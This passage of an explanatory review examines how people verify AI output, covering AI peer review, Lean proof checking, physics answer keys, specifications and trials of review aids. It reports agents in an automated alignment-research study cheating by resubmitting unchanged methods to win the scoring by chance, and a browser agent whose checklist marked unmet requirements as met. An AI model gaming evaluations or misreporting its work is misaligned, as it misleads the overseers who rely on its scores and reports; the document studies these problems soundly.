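One of the AI's criticisms shows how a reviewer can verify something they did not think of. The AI had read the code for a method of simulating molecules and found that the code passed a matrix to a standard equation solver without first checking for a condition that makes the solver fail. It quoted the line of code and the solver's documentation, and reported that a small test using a matrix with that condition produced an error. A scientist reviewing the criticism could repeat that test in minutes, but deciding whether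 the failure matters for real simulations is harder and still requires the scientist's judgement.

Other criticisms are much harder to assess without specialist knowledge. Kim and colleagues found 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews. Most of the incorrect criticisms came from lacking knowledge of a subfield's conventions, losing track of material spread over long papers and supplements, or exaggerating small problems. If an AI review objected to a method that everyone in the field accepts for good reason, a specialist would recognise the mistake, but a journal editor from another field might pass the objection on to the authors as a serious flaw.

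Several AI reviewers would not provide several independent opinions. The overlap between AI reviewers was 21%, compared with 3% between human reviewers, even though the three models came from three companies. An editor who received the same objection from all of them might give it too much weight. The sample also contains only papers that these journals eventually published, so we can't tell from it how often human or AI reviewers would have kept a good paper from being published.

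### Which mistake costs more

Reviewers of new ideas can back a bad one or reject a good one. If an idea is easy to test and the result is clear, people soon find out that they backed a bad one. They may never find out that they rejected a good one, because nobody runs the experiment that would reveal it, so rejecting everything doubtful looks safer than it is.

How strict reviewers should be depends on how much a good idea is worth compared with the cost of running an experiment. Suppose AI agents propose 100 experiments, ten of them good, and reviewers reject 70% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones.

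| | Experiments run | Good ideas found |
|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 100 | 10 |
| Run what the reviewers accept | 34 | 7 |
| Run 34 chosen at random | 34 | 3.4 on average |

Review saves 66 experiments and loses three good ideas, or 22 experiments saved for each idea lost. A laboratory that can run all 100 experiments should skip the review if a good idea is worth more than 22 experiments, but one that can run only 34 should keep it, because the reviewers find about twice as many good ideas as picking 34 at random would.

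The case for running more experiments gets stronger if they get cheaper. Kong and colleagues mention a system that produces a complete research paper for about $15, though the paper is only useful as a test if its results are reliable. The case is also stronger if reviewers penalise novelty, as they did in the grant competition, because the three good ideas they reject will then tend to be the most novel, and those may be worth far more than the average good idea.

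*rTaste* uses a design that can count both kinds of mistake. Agents read a recent paper and propose five small, inexpensive experiments. The researchers then compare what the agents expected with the results of every proposal, including those a reviewer might have rejected. The agents were weaker judges of their own proposals. On average, a team of agents did not propose measurably better experiments than a single agent using the same model.

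This arithmetic doesn't apply when a trial can't expose a bad idea. A proposed method for showing that an AI system is safe might pass every small experiment and fail only after release, the situation that concerned Bowkis and colleagues. Accepting a bad method could then do lasting harm, while rejecting a good one might cause some months of delay. Stricter review makes sense here, even if it wrongly rejects some sound methods, but strictness alone won't help reviewers tell which methods are sound.

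## New results that a proof checker or a test can check

Some AI output is new to the reviewer but still easy to check. Few people know the factors of 1,022,117, but if an AI system answers 1,009 × 1,013, anyone can check by multiplying the two numbers, without trusting the system or knowing how it found them. A scientist reviewing an unfamiliar research proposal, by contrast, may have no answer key and little but prior knowledge to judge it by. The argument that useful output is hard to check depends on reviewers having only their own knowledge to go on, but someone checking the factors can also use arithmetic.

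Multiplying the two numbers shows that they are factors of 1,022,117, but not that they are prime. Showing that it has no other factors would require a further check. More elaborate checks also settle only the claims they test.

### How Lean checks a proof

Most proofs are much harder to check than a multiplication. Referees read them line by line and sometimes miss a gap. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally check every result they rely on. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant introduced in 2013, lets a computer check proofs.

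The author writes the theorem in Lean's language, then a proof in which every step must follow from a definition, an earlier result or a basic rule of logic. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the author could write the numbers as 2a and 2b and show that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Lean accepts that equation only if the proof supplies a rule to justify it, such as the distributive law, which is already in Lean's library, Mathlib. If the author wrote 2(a − b) by mistake, Lean would reject the proof, but a person reading a long paper could easily overlook the wrong sign.

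A small part of Lean called the kernel makes the final decision on whether a proof is valid. It applies the same rules whether a person or an AI found the proof, so reviewers don't need to trust whoever wrote it. But the kernel can have faults. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a blog post, mentions a past bug of the kind that could let a false proof through. Lean's creator points out in *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) that people can guard against such bugs by exporting a proof and checking it independently.

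Translating a proof into Lean used to be the main obstacle, but AI has made it much easier. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. In this field, AI has made it easier to check results as well as to produce them.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that solve or make progress on 372 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Referees cannot read papers nearly that fast. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code.

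OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the mistake, because Lean would have rejected the faulty step.

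The three withdrawals are weak evidence of how reliable the other manuscripts are. They amount to under 1% of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code, but nobody knows how many errors remain undiscovered in the rest. In notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warns that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

Lean code also doesn't guarantee that a computer has checked a paper's main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in about 38 cases (13%) the code doesn't even state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could have thought the code proved the conjecture.

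### Whether the theorem is the one announced

Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what the paper says in words. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. In ordinary notation, the post's Lean version reads:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

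This looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

People would soon notice that mistake, because any attempt to prove the statement would fail. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone limited a, b and c to positive numbers but accidentally required n to be a multiple of 4. That case follows from a short argument that Fermat knew. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might take it for a proof of the whole theorem, which mathematicians did not prove until the 1990s.

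Anyone who knows both Lean and the subject could spot either mistake in a minute. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so having to read only the statement saves a reviewer a lot of work. But some statements are very long. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which lacks some of the necessary definitions. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of AI-written code determine the meaning of the theorem's statement.

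The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. The author thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the classification false and therefore unprovable. This reasoning does not rule out a mistake that makes a theorem weaker.

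An AI system may also write the formal statement. Axiom's tool takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and looks for a proof, and a separate checker then verifies every step, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). The checker doesn't verify the translation, so a person still has to compare the Lean statement with the original problem.

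OpenAI offered a formal theorem as the test of its claim to have constructed quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that a committee of physicists and mathematicians reviewed the work and found the theorem at first "a bit too weak" to establish the claim. The committee wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's work passed. Noticing the gap took specialist knowledge, but a computer could check whether the formal proof was valid.

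The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. Lean doesn't check attribution either. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) covers similar complaints about earlier results. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians.

Finally, somebody has to run the check, which can take a lot of computing power and memory. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The Xena post reports that its author ran out of memory trying to compile the proof, and succeeded only after Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

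### Answer keys that were wrong

Many calculations in physics end in a number, which a reviewer can compare with a known answer. The comparison takes seconds, but it works only if the known answer is right.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*. They estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. They asked for solutions that were easy to check but hard to guess, and turned the answers into numbers so that they could be graded automatically. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

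Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had written the questions, they learned that the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases. A reviewer who trusted the original answer key would have wrongly rejected those answers.

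Chandra and colleagues don't say how many answers this involved. If there were three, for example, Astra's original score would have been 46 out of 50, and at least 6% of the experts' answers would have been wrong. The true share could be higher, because the key was questioned when Astra disagreed with it. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, Astra's answer would have been marked correct.

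Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks and also found broken evaluations. An expert's answer key is therefore not a fully independent check, because it records that expert's prior opinion. When the AI disagrees with the key, someone needs to compare the two derivations and find the step where they diverge. This takes longer than comparing two numbers, but it can show which answer is wrong.

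The researchers also chose these problems because their answers were easy to check, so the results don't show that most work in physics is easy to check. Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and worked out how to turn the question into a calculation. In their experience, agents were much weaker at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier one when stuck.

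### Is checking generally easier than producing?

The AI researcher Jason Wei has argued that many tasks are much easier to check than to do, and that AI will master the easily checked ones first because developers can train models on results they can score. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check.

Sceptics answer with cases where checking is harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no single method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. Similarly, it is easy to choose two large primes and multiply them, but someone who saw only the product would apparently have to factor it to confirm that it came from exactly two primes.

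In both examples, the reviewer can ask for evidence. Checking the product becomes easy if the two primes come with it, and the reviewer can send back any program that doesn't come with a clear reason why it will stop. Lean's kernel likewise checks a proof that someone else has supplied and doesn't have to find one. But a reviewer who rejects everything that lacks a proof will also reject some right answers, and for a business strategy or a legal analysis there may be no proof to ask for.

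The two sides also disagree about how much it helps to have faults pointed out. A security flaw in a large program may be very hard to find but easy to confirm once someone shows where it is. Optimists conclude that AI reviewers could find the flaws and people could confirm them. Sceptics reply that confirming and repairing ten flaws doesn't show that there isn't an eleventh. One example proves that a program has a flaw, but reviewers usually need to know that it has none, which is a claim about every possible input. That is especially hard to establish if someone is trying to deceive them, because an attacker needs to hide only one flaw and the reviewer has to look everywhere.

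Everyday experience may make checking seem easier than it is. People prefer to delegate work they can check, so most of their experience of checking comes from that kind of work. They also can't cite examples of errors that nobody can recognise.

Much of the dispute arises because the two sides have different tasks in mind. Checking takes little effort when the producer can supply evidence that settles the claim, such as a factorisation or a formal proof. It takes far more when the claim covers cases that nobody has examined, or when judging the evidence requires expertise. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, makes a similar distinction in university mathematics, where some checks are easy but limited and others require nearly as much skill as doing the work. Osano proposes that, to be safe, students should delegate to AI only as much as they can independently verify.

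### Specifications as checks

Programmers can make new code easier to check by first writing down what it must do, and they can sometimes prove that the code does it. De Moura describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a data compression library, into Lean, got the Lean version to pass the library's tests and then proved it correct for every possible input. Tests alone would have covered only the inputs that somebody thought to include.

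"Correct" here still means correct according to a written specification. If a specification said only that compressing a file and then decompressing it must return the original, a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it.

Tests based on a specification are weaker than a proof but much easier to write. Zietsman (2026) studied executable specifications, which are examples of required behaviour that a computer can run as tests. One requires the last page of a ten-item list to show items 6 to 10 when each page holds five. In three small experiments, Zietsman planted one bug in each of five short functions and compared these specifications with AI reviewers that saw only the code.

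In the first experiment, Anthropic's Claude found every textbook bug, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every attempt. The reviewers had more trouble when the code broke a professional convention that they couldn't infer from the code. The table shows how many times out of five each of four reviewers found the bug in the third experiment, in March 2026.

| What the code calculated or checked | Claude | OpenAI's Codex | Google's Gemini | Amazon Q |
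|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for an aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start and end of a gas-trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| An electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The reviewers found the bug in 57 of 100 attempts. The fuel code had swapped the required reserves, which are 30 minutes for jets and 45 minutes for piston aircraft. In all five attempts, Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule and approved the code. All four reviewers missed the rule that certain codes for the cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis.

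The specifications caught every bug, but Zietsman had targeted them at those bugs, so this doesn't show how well specifications work in practice. The models are also no longer current, and newer ones may know more of these conventions. The AI reviewers' misses are more informative, because they suggest that AI reviewers, like people, have trouble with errors outside what they know. An expert can write the fuel rule into a specification once, and later reviewers don't need to know it. But a specification can't include a rule that nobody thought to write down, so whoever writes it takes on some of the difficulty that reviewers had.

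### Research scored by benchmarks

Researchers can also judge an unfamiliar idea by trying it and measuring the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and obeying harmful requests in disguise. Each agent proposed a method and trained a model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

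share = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The program combined these shares by taking their geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero overall.

This meant nobody had to guess beforehand whether an idea was promising, as reviewers of research proposals must. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also proposed methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

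The agents' score is also inflated because it was the best of about 150. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high. Some agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as involving cheating, and 26 of those were such resubmissions.

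To guard against flukes, Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on another benchmark, which the agents never saw. The top-ranked method still beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten problems. They also audited the models in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the agents' methods reduced such behaviour in almost every comparison.

In two further runs, the agents could submit only methods that an AI judge considered novel enough. For sycophancy, the best method then scored 64 for novelty, compared with 39 in the ordinary runs and 36 for the human ideas. For power seeking, it scored 66, compared with 42 and 41. The program could score these methods in the same way as any others, and they did at least as well on the benchmarks. In the audits, the novel method for power seeking did much better, but the one for sycophancy did worse, which its benchmark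 score had not indicated.

The benchmarks covered only kinds of bad behaviour that people had already noticed and learned to measure, so an agent could not use them to fix a new or very rare kind. The researchers checked for side effects only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction following, so a method that made a model worse at writing code might have passed. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some problems may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Detecting those reliably could take many long runs, so agents could no longer try hundreds of ideas with little time or compute.

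## Trials of ways to improve review

Most AI output has no proof checker or benchmark to test it, so a person still has to judge it. Researchers have tried to help reviewers with warnings, AI helpers, citations, feedback and second opinions. Each remedy may raise d′ by giving reviewers new evidence, or it may only change how readily they reject everything, without raising d′.

### Warning signals

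Reviewers can use a warning signal to decide which outputs to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), 72 physicians with training in AI diagnosed cases with advice from a language model. Showing them a cue about the AI's accuracy and a traffic-light signal based on three other models raised their scores by 7.6 points. For comparison, wrong advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues.

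The combined result doesn't show which signal helped. A statement of the AI's overall accuracy can only change how wary people are of all its output, whereas a traffic light can distinguish between cases.

The traffic light can also be wrong. Reviewers have less reason to check a wrong diagnosis when the light is green, and they may reject a right one when it is red. How often this happens depends on how well the signal tracks errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how well two models' stated confidence in their own answers did so. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, Claude Sonnet was more confident in the right one 73% of the time and Gemini 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

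If a traffic light separates right answers from wrong ones as well as Sonnet's stated confidence does, and is set to turn red for 60% of wrong answers, it will also turn red for about 27% of right answers. This assumes that confidence follows a normal distribution.

| Per 100 answers | AI right on 65 | AI right on 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Red light, AI wrong | 21 | 6 |
| Red light, AI right | 18 | 24 |
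| Green light, AI wrong | 14 | 4 |
| Green light, AI right | 47 | 66 |

With the weaker AI, nearly a quarter of the green lights appear beside wrong answers. Green lights are much more reliable with the stronger AI, but 24 of the 30 red lights are false alarms. Reviewers might come to ignore the red lights, as many doctors seem to do with medication alerts.

A light based on other models' answers may work better than one based on a model's assessment of its own answer, but only where the models make different mistakes. The figures from Shi and colleagues imply that Gemini was also wrong on roughly three quarters of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. If both gave the same wrong answer, a light based on their agreement would stay green.

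Another proposal is to show the AI's reading only to doctors who are unsure. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School suggested this in a talk about a study of 227 radiologists, which is described in the conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. AI assistance did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. It worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain advice made performance worse. Hiding the reading from confident doctors would protect the right answers they already had, but unsure doctors are poorly placed to resist a confident mistake by the AI.

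### AI helpers

An AI can also help people work through a question instead of flagging doubtful answers. Shi and colleagues tested two such helpers on 3,957 items, using 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters. Many of the items involved overseeing AI, such as spotting a deceptive answer or an agent's unsafe plan. One helper, based on Sonnet, offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason. The other, based on Gemini, split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about.

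The researchers took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer and compared it with the answer the model gave alone. They defined two measures:

opportunity = share of items on which people are right and the model is wrong

risk = share of items on which people are wrong and the model is right

These correspond to the shares of correctable errors and added answers, but for a committee of three instead of a single reviewer. In the table below, the figures for items the model got right and for the opportunity and risk with a helper are calculated from the paper's other results.

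| | People right, all items | People right when model wrong | People right when model right | Opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% | 12.7% | 15.5% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% | 7.1% | 10.7% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% | 8.0% | 6.9% |

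Overall accuracy barely changed, but people with a helper agreed with the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so they caught fewer of its errors. A perfect judge who chose between the unaided people's answers and Sonnet's would be right on 78% of items, which is Sonnet's own accuracy plus the opportunity (the share of items that people got right and Sonnet got wrong). With the candidate answers, that figure falls to about 72%.

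Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing between a person's answer and a model's, using 260 combinations of datasets, confidence signals and pairings of people with models. Even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points lower than always using the better of the two sources.

The candidate answers were meant to help people notice when the model's top-ranked answer was wrong. But when that answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time in a set of questions about deception and 16% of the time in a set about people's values and emotions. They couldn't see the model's ranking, so they weren't simply deferring to it. Presumably they found the wrong answers more convincing.

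The safety items show the same tendency. In one dataset, people recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions. With help, they were more accurate on safe plans, which suggests that they had become more willing to call a plan safe.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so they do not establish that the helpers caused the changes. The advice raters saw also sometimes differed from the model's solo answer. On two sets of factual questions, for instance, the solo models could search the web but the helpers could not. Results varied widely between tasks. Both helpers raised accuracy by over 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but the candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on one of the factual sets. Still, the main finding agrees with the earlier experiment on 122 questions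 the AI was unsure about, in which candidate answers helped people only where the AI was right.

### Evidence placed beside the claim

People may do better with material they can check for themselves. Shi and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence without the AI's verdict.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that gives both a recommendation and the evidence for it. When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the company that owns the debt can ask the court for a default judgment in its favour. Court staff must first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. The files average about 55 pages, and staff in Los Angeles have about four minutes for each case. For each requirement, the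 assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the relevant lines or tables, which the reviewer can open in the original document.

The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant, for up to ten minutes each. On average, students with the assistant judged each requirement 5.3 points more accurately and 25.9% faster. They were also better at telling defective cases from sound ones. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

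| What the defect should have done | Defective cases | Defective cases rejected, without and with the assistant | Sound cases accepted, without and with | d′, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the judgment | 11 | 73%, 82% | 82%, 91% | 1.5, 2.3 |
| Reduced the amount | 18 | 61%, 94% | 93%, 91% | 1.8, 2.9 |
| Required an amended claim | 44 | 86%, 89% | 69%, 82% | 1.6, 2.1 |

Students who copied the assistant would also have improved, because it was more accurate than they were. Averaged over the seven requirements, unaided students were right 88% of the time, the assistant alone 93% and students with the assistant 94%. So the students' overrides did slightly more good than harm, though the one-point difference may be due to chance. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided. They usually followed the assistant when it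 was right, which raised their accuracy more than the accepted mistakes lowered it.

The citations probably helped because most of the work was searching. A student who knows which page states the date of the last payment can check it in seconds. Requirements that involved searching many pages showed the largest gains, while one that involved comparing two specific documents showed almost no gain. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites consistent evidence from five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice only when checking took less effort than solving the task.

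But nobody in the court study saw the recommendations without the quotes, so it can't show how much the quotes helped. Quotes are also less useful for catching some mistakes than others. A reviewer can use a quote to confirm that a document contains a date, but not to rule out a conflicting date elsewhere in the file.

The evidence is also less useful when it comes from the AI's own account. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent that uses a web browser for them. Each study had 12 participants, who were employees of a large technology company. The agent keeps a trace, a log of its steps with screenshots.

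In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

The researchers then tried different summaries of the trace. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

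In the last study, participants saw either the ordinary trace or one with the checklist added. The checklist cut the average time they took to identify a wrong answer from 271 seconds to 230. Overall accuracy was 77% with the checklist and 73% without it, but the published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers in both conditions. The difference came from participants with the checklist rejecting two fewer correct answers. When participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it.

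The checklist put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. The quotes in the court study, by contrast, came from documents that the AI had not written.

### Answering first

People can also be made to think before they accept an AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

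| | AI wrong | AI right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Saw the suggestion at once | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| Had to answer first, wait or click | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

The extra step recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people had lost to wrong suggestions. But people also seem to have used right suggestions less, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly. If the same percentages held for other AIs, the extra step would lower accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. Answering first did not work significantly better than waiting or clicking. People tended to handle wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked least.

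Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a trial in which three techniques of this kind did not reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In the heart-sound study, answering first did not help the physicians either.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to diagnose written cases either before or after seeing a customised GPT-4's analysis. Those who answered first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. The AI was accurate on these cases and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial mostly tested whether doctors would take good advice. It can't show whether answering first would have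 protected them from bad advice.

Doctors in the trial who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI's supposedly independent analysis then tended to repeat them. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. Models given a clinician's list of possible diagnoses that left out the right one were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it in their own. An expert's list that contained the right diagnosis made them 20.4 percentage points more likely to include it, partly because they could copy it from the list.

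The misleading lists barely affected some newer models, but they lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 29.8 points. If the AI repeats a doctor's mistake, the doctor may take that as confirmation. The remedy is for the AI, too, to answer before it sees the doctor's view.

### Feedback on the AI's past answers

Reviewers who learn how often an AI has been right can adjust their trust in it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this. In the largest of four experiments, 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then went back over five of them with advice from an AI. About half discussed the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the rest saw only a one-line hint.

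On the first four questions, the assistant was always right for some students and always wrong for others. Some students learned the correct answer after each question. On the fifth, the assistant always argued against a correct answer that the student had been confident about. The table shows how many of the students who discussed the questions gave up that answer.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
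|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, students didn't learn to distrust the assistant that was always wrong. The difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. With feedback, far fewer believed the bad assistant, but far more believed the good one, which was wrong for the first time on the fifth question. They had learned how much to trust each assistant, but not how to recognise a mistake. Feedback is still useful when an AI is bad, but when the AI is good, it encourages people to accept rare errors along with the right answers.

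What the students already knew made some difference. In two of the other experiments, the first discussion was about a question the student had answered confidently. When the assistant disagreed, it persuaded 84% of students if its claim was true and 57% if it was false. The last discussion was about a question on which the student had little confidence, and true claims no longer had an advantage. In the experiment with feedback, 76% accepted a true claim and 82% a false one. This comparison was exploratory and the questions were unusually hard, but the result is what one would expect if people can test an argument only against what they know.

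Feedback may help more when errors follow a pattern. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* caught more silent defects after learning that code they had approved was wrong, perhaps because the next tasks contained similar defects. The students' questions had little in common, so one mistake revealed little about the next.

### A second model as reviewer

Many software teams now have a second model check an agent's code before anyone merges it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested this on 90 proposed fixes (patches) for the web framework Django. All passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Three of Anthropic's models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The models could read the code and run their own tests. The d′ values are calculated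 from the counts behind the percentages.

| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Right patches rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low | 65% | 6% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, medium | 60% | 9% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | 1.4 |
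| Claude Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | 0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, medium | 64% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | 1.2 |

More effort made Opus a better judge, since it caught more wrong patches without rejecting more right ones. Going from low to medium effort mainly made Haiku stricter, and it became clearly better at telling right patches from wrong ones only at high effort. There were only 35 right patches, so a few more or fewer rejections would noticeably change the d′ values.

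The reviewers accepted at least 45% of wrong patches at every setting. If one patch in six is wrong, as in a large collection of earlier Django patches, a review by Opus at medium effort would raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%. That may well be worth about 9 cents a review, but it leaves many errors for someone else to find.

Part of the reviewers' apparent failure may come from how the patches were labelled. An AI model compared the stricter tests with the original bug reports and judged that 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong had failed a test of something the report did not ask for. It found only six in which the report clearly required the tested behaviour, and Opus at medium effort accepted one of these. Two of the three authors work for a company whose product uses such reviewers, but they published their data, and their conclusion that no setting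 makes the reviewers a strong safeguard against wrong patches does not favour the product.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the comments still named the defect for which the patch was labeled wrong. A programmer who read those comments could test the claim and decide whether the defect mattered, but a team that used only the verdict to block or merge code would miss them.

Familiarity with the code did not seem to help. Opus had apparently seen many of the official fixes in training, and it accepted 71% of wrong patches when it relied on its memory of a fix, compared with 46% otherwise. The patches may have been harder in the cases where it relied on memory, which could explain the difference. But Opus may also have approved patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, without checking whether they worked, as a person who knew the fix might.

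### New evidence or a different threshold

Reviewers get more evidence from quotations from the original documents, or from a second model that runs the code or identifies a defect they can test. A traffic-light rating also adds some evidence, as long as the models that produce it don't share the first model's mistakes. The evidence helps only if reviewers can check it or have good reason to trust its source. The agent's checklist gave people more to read but did not help them catch more errors, partly because its ticks repeated the agent's own claims.

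Feedback on unrelated questions and statements of overall accuracy mostly change how readily people reject output. That is worth doing if reviewers trust a poor system too much or a good one too little, but being equally ready to reject every answer can't be right for both the good and the bad answers of the same system. The helpers that Shi and colleagues tested seem to have moved people the other way, towards accepting whatever the model favoured.

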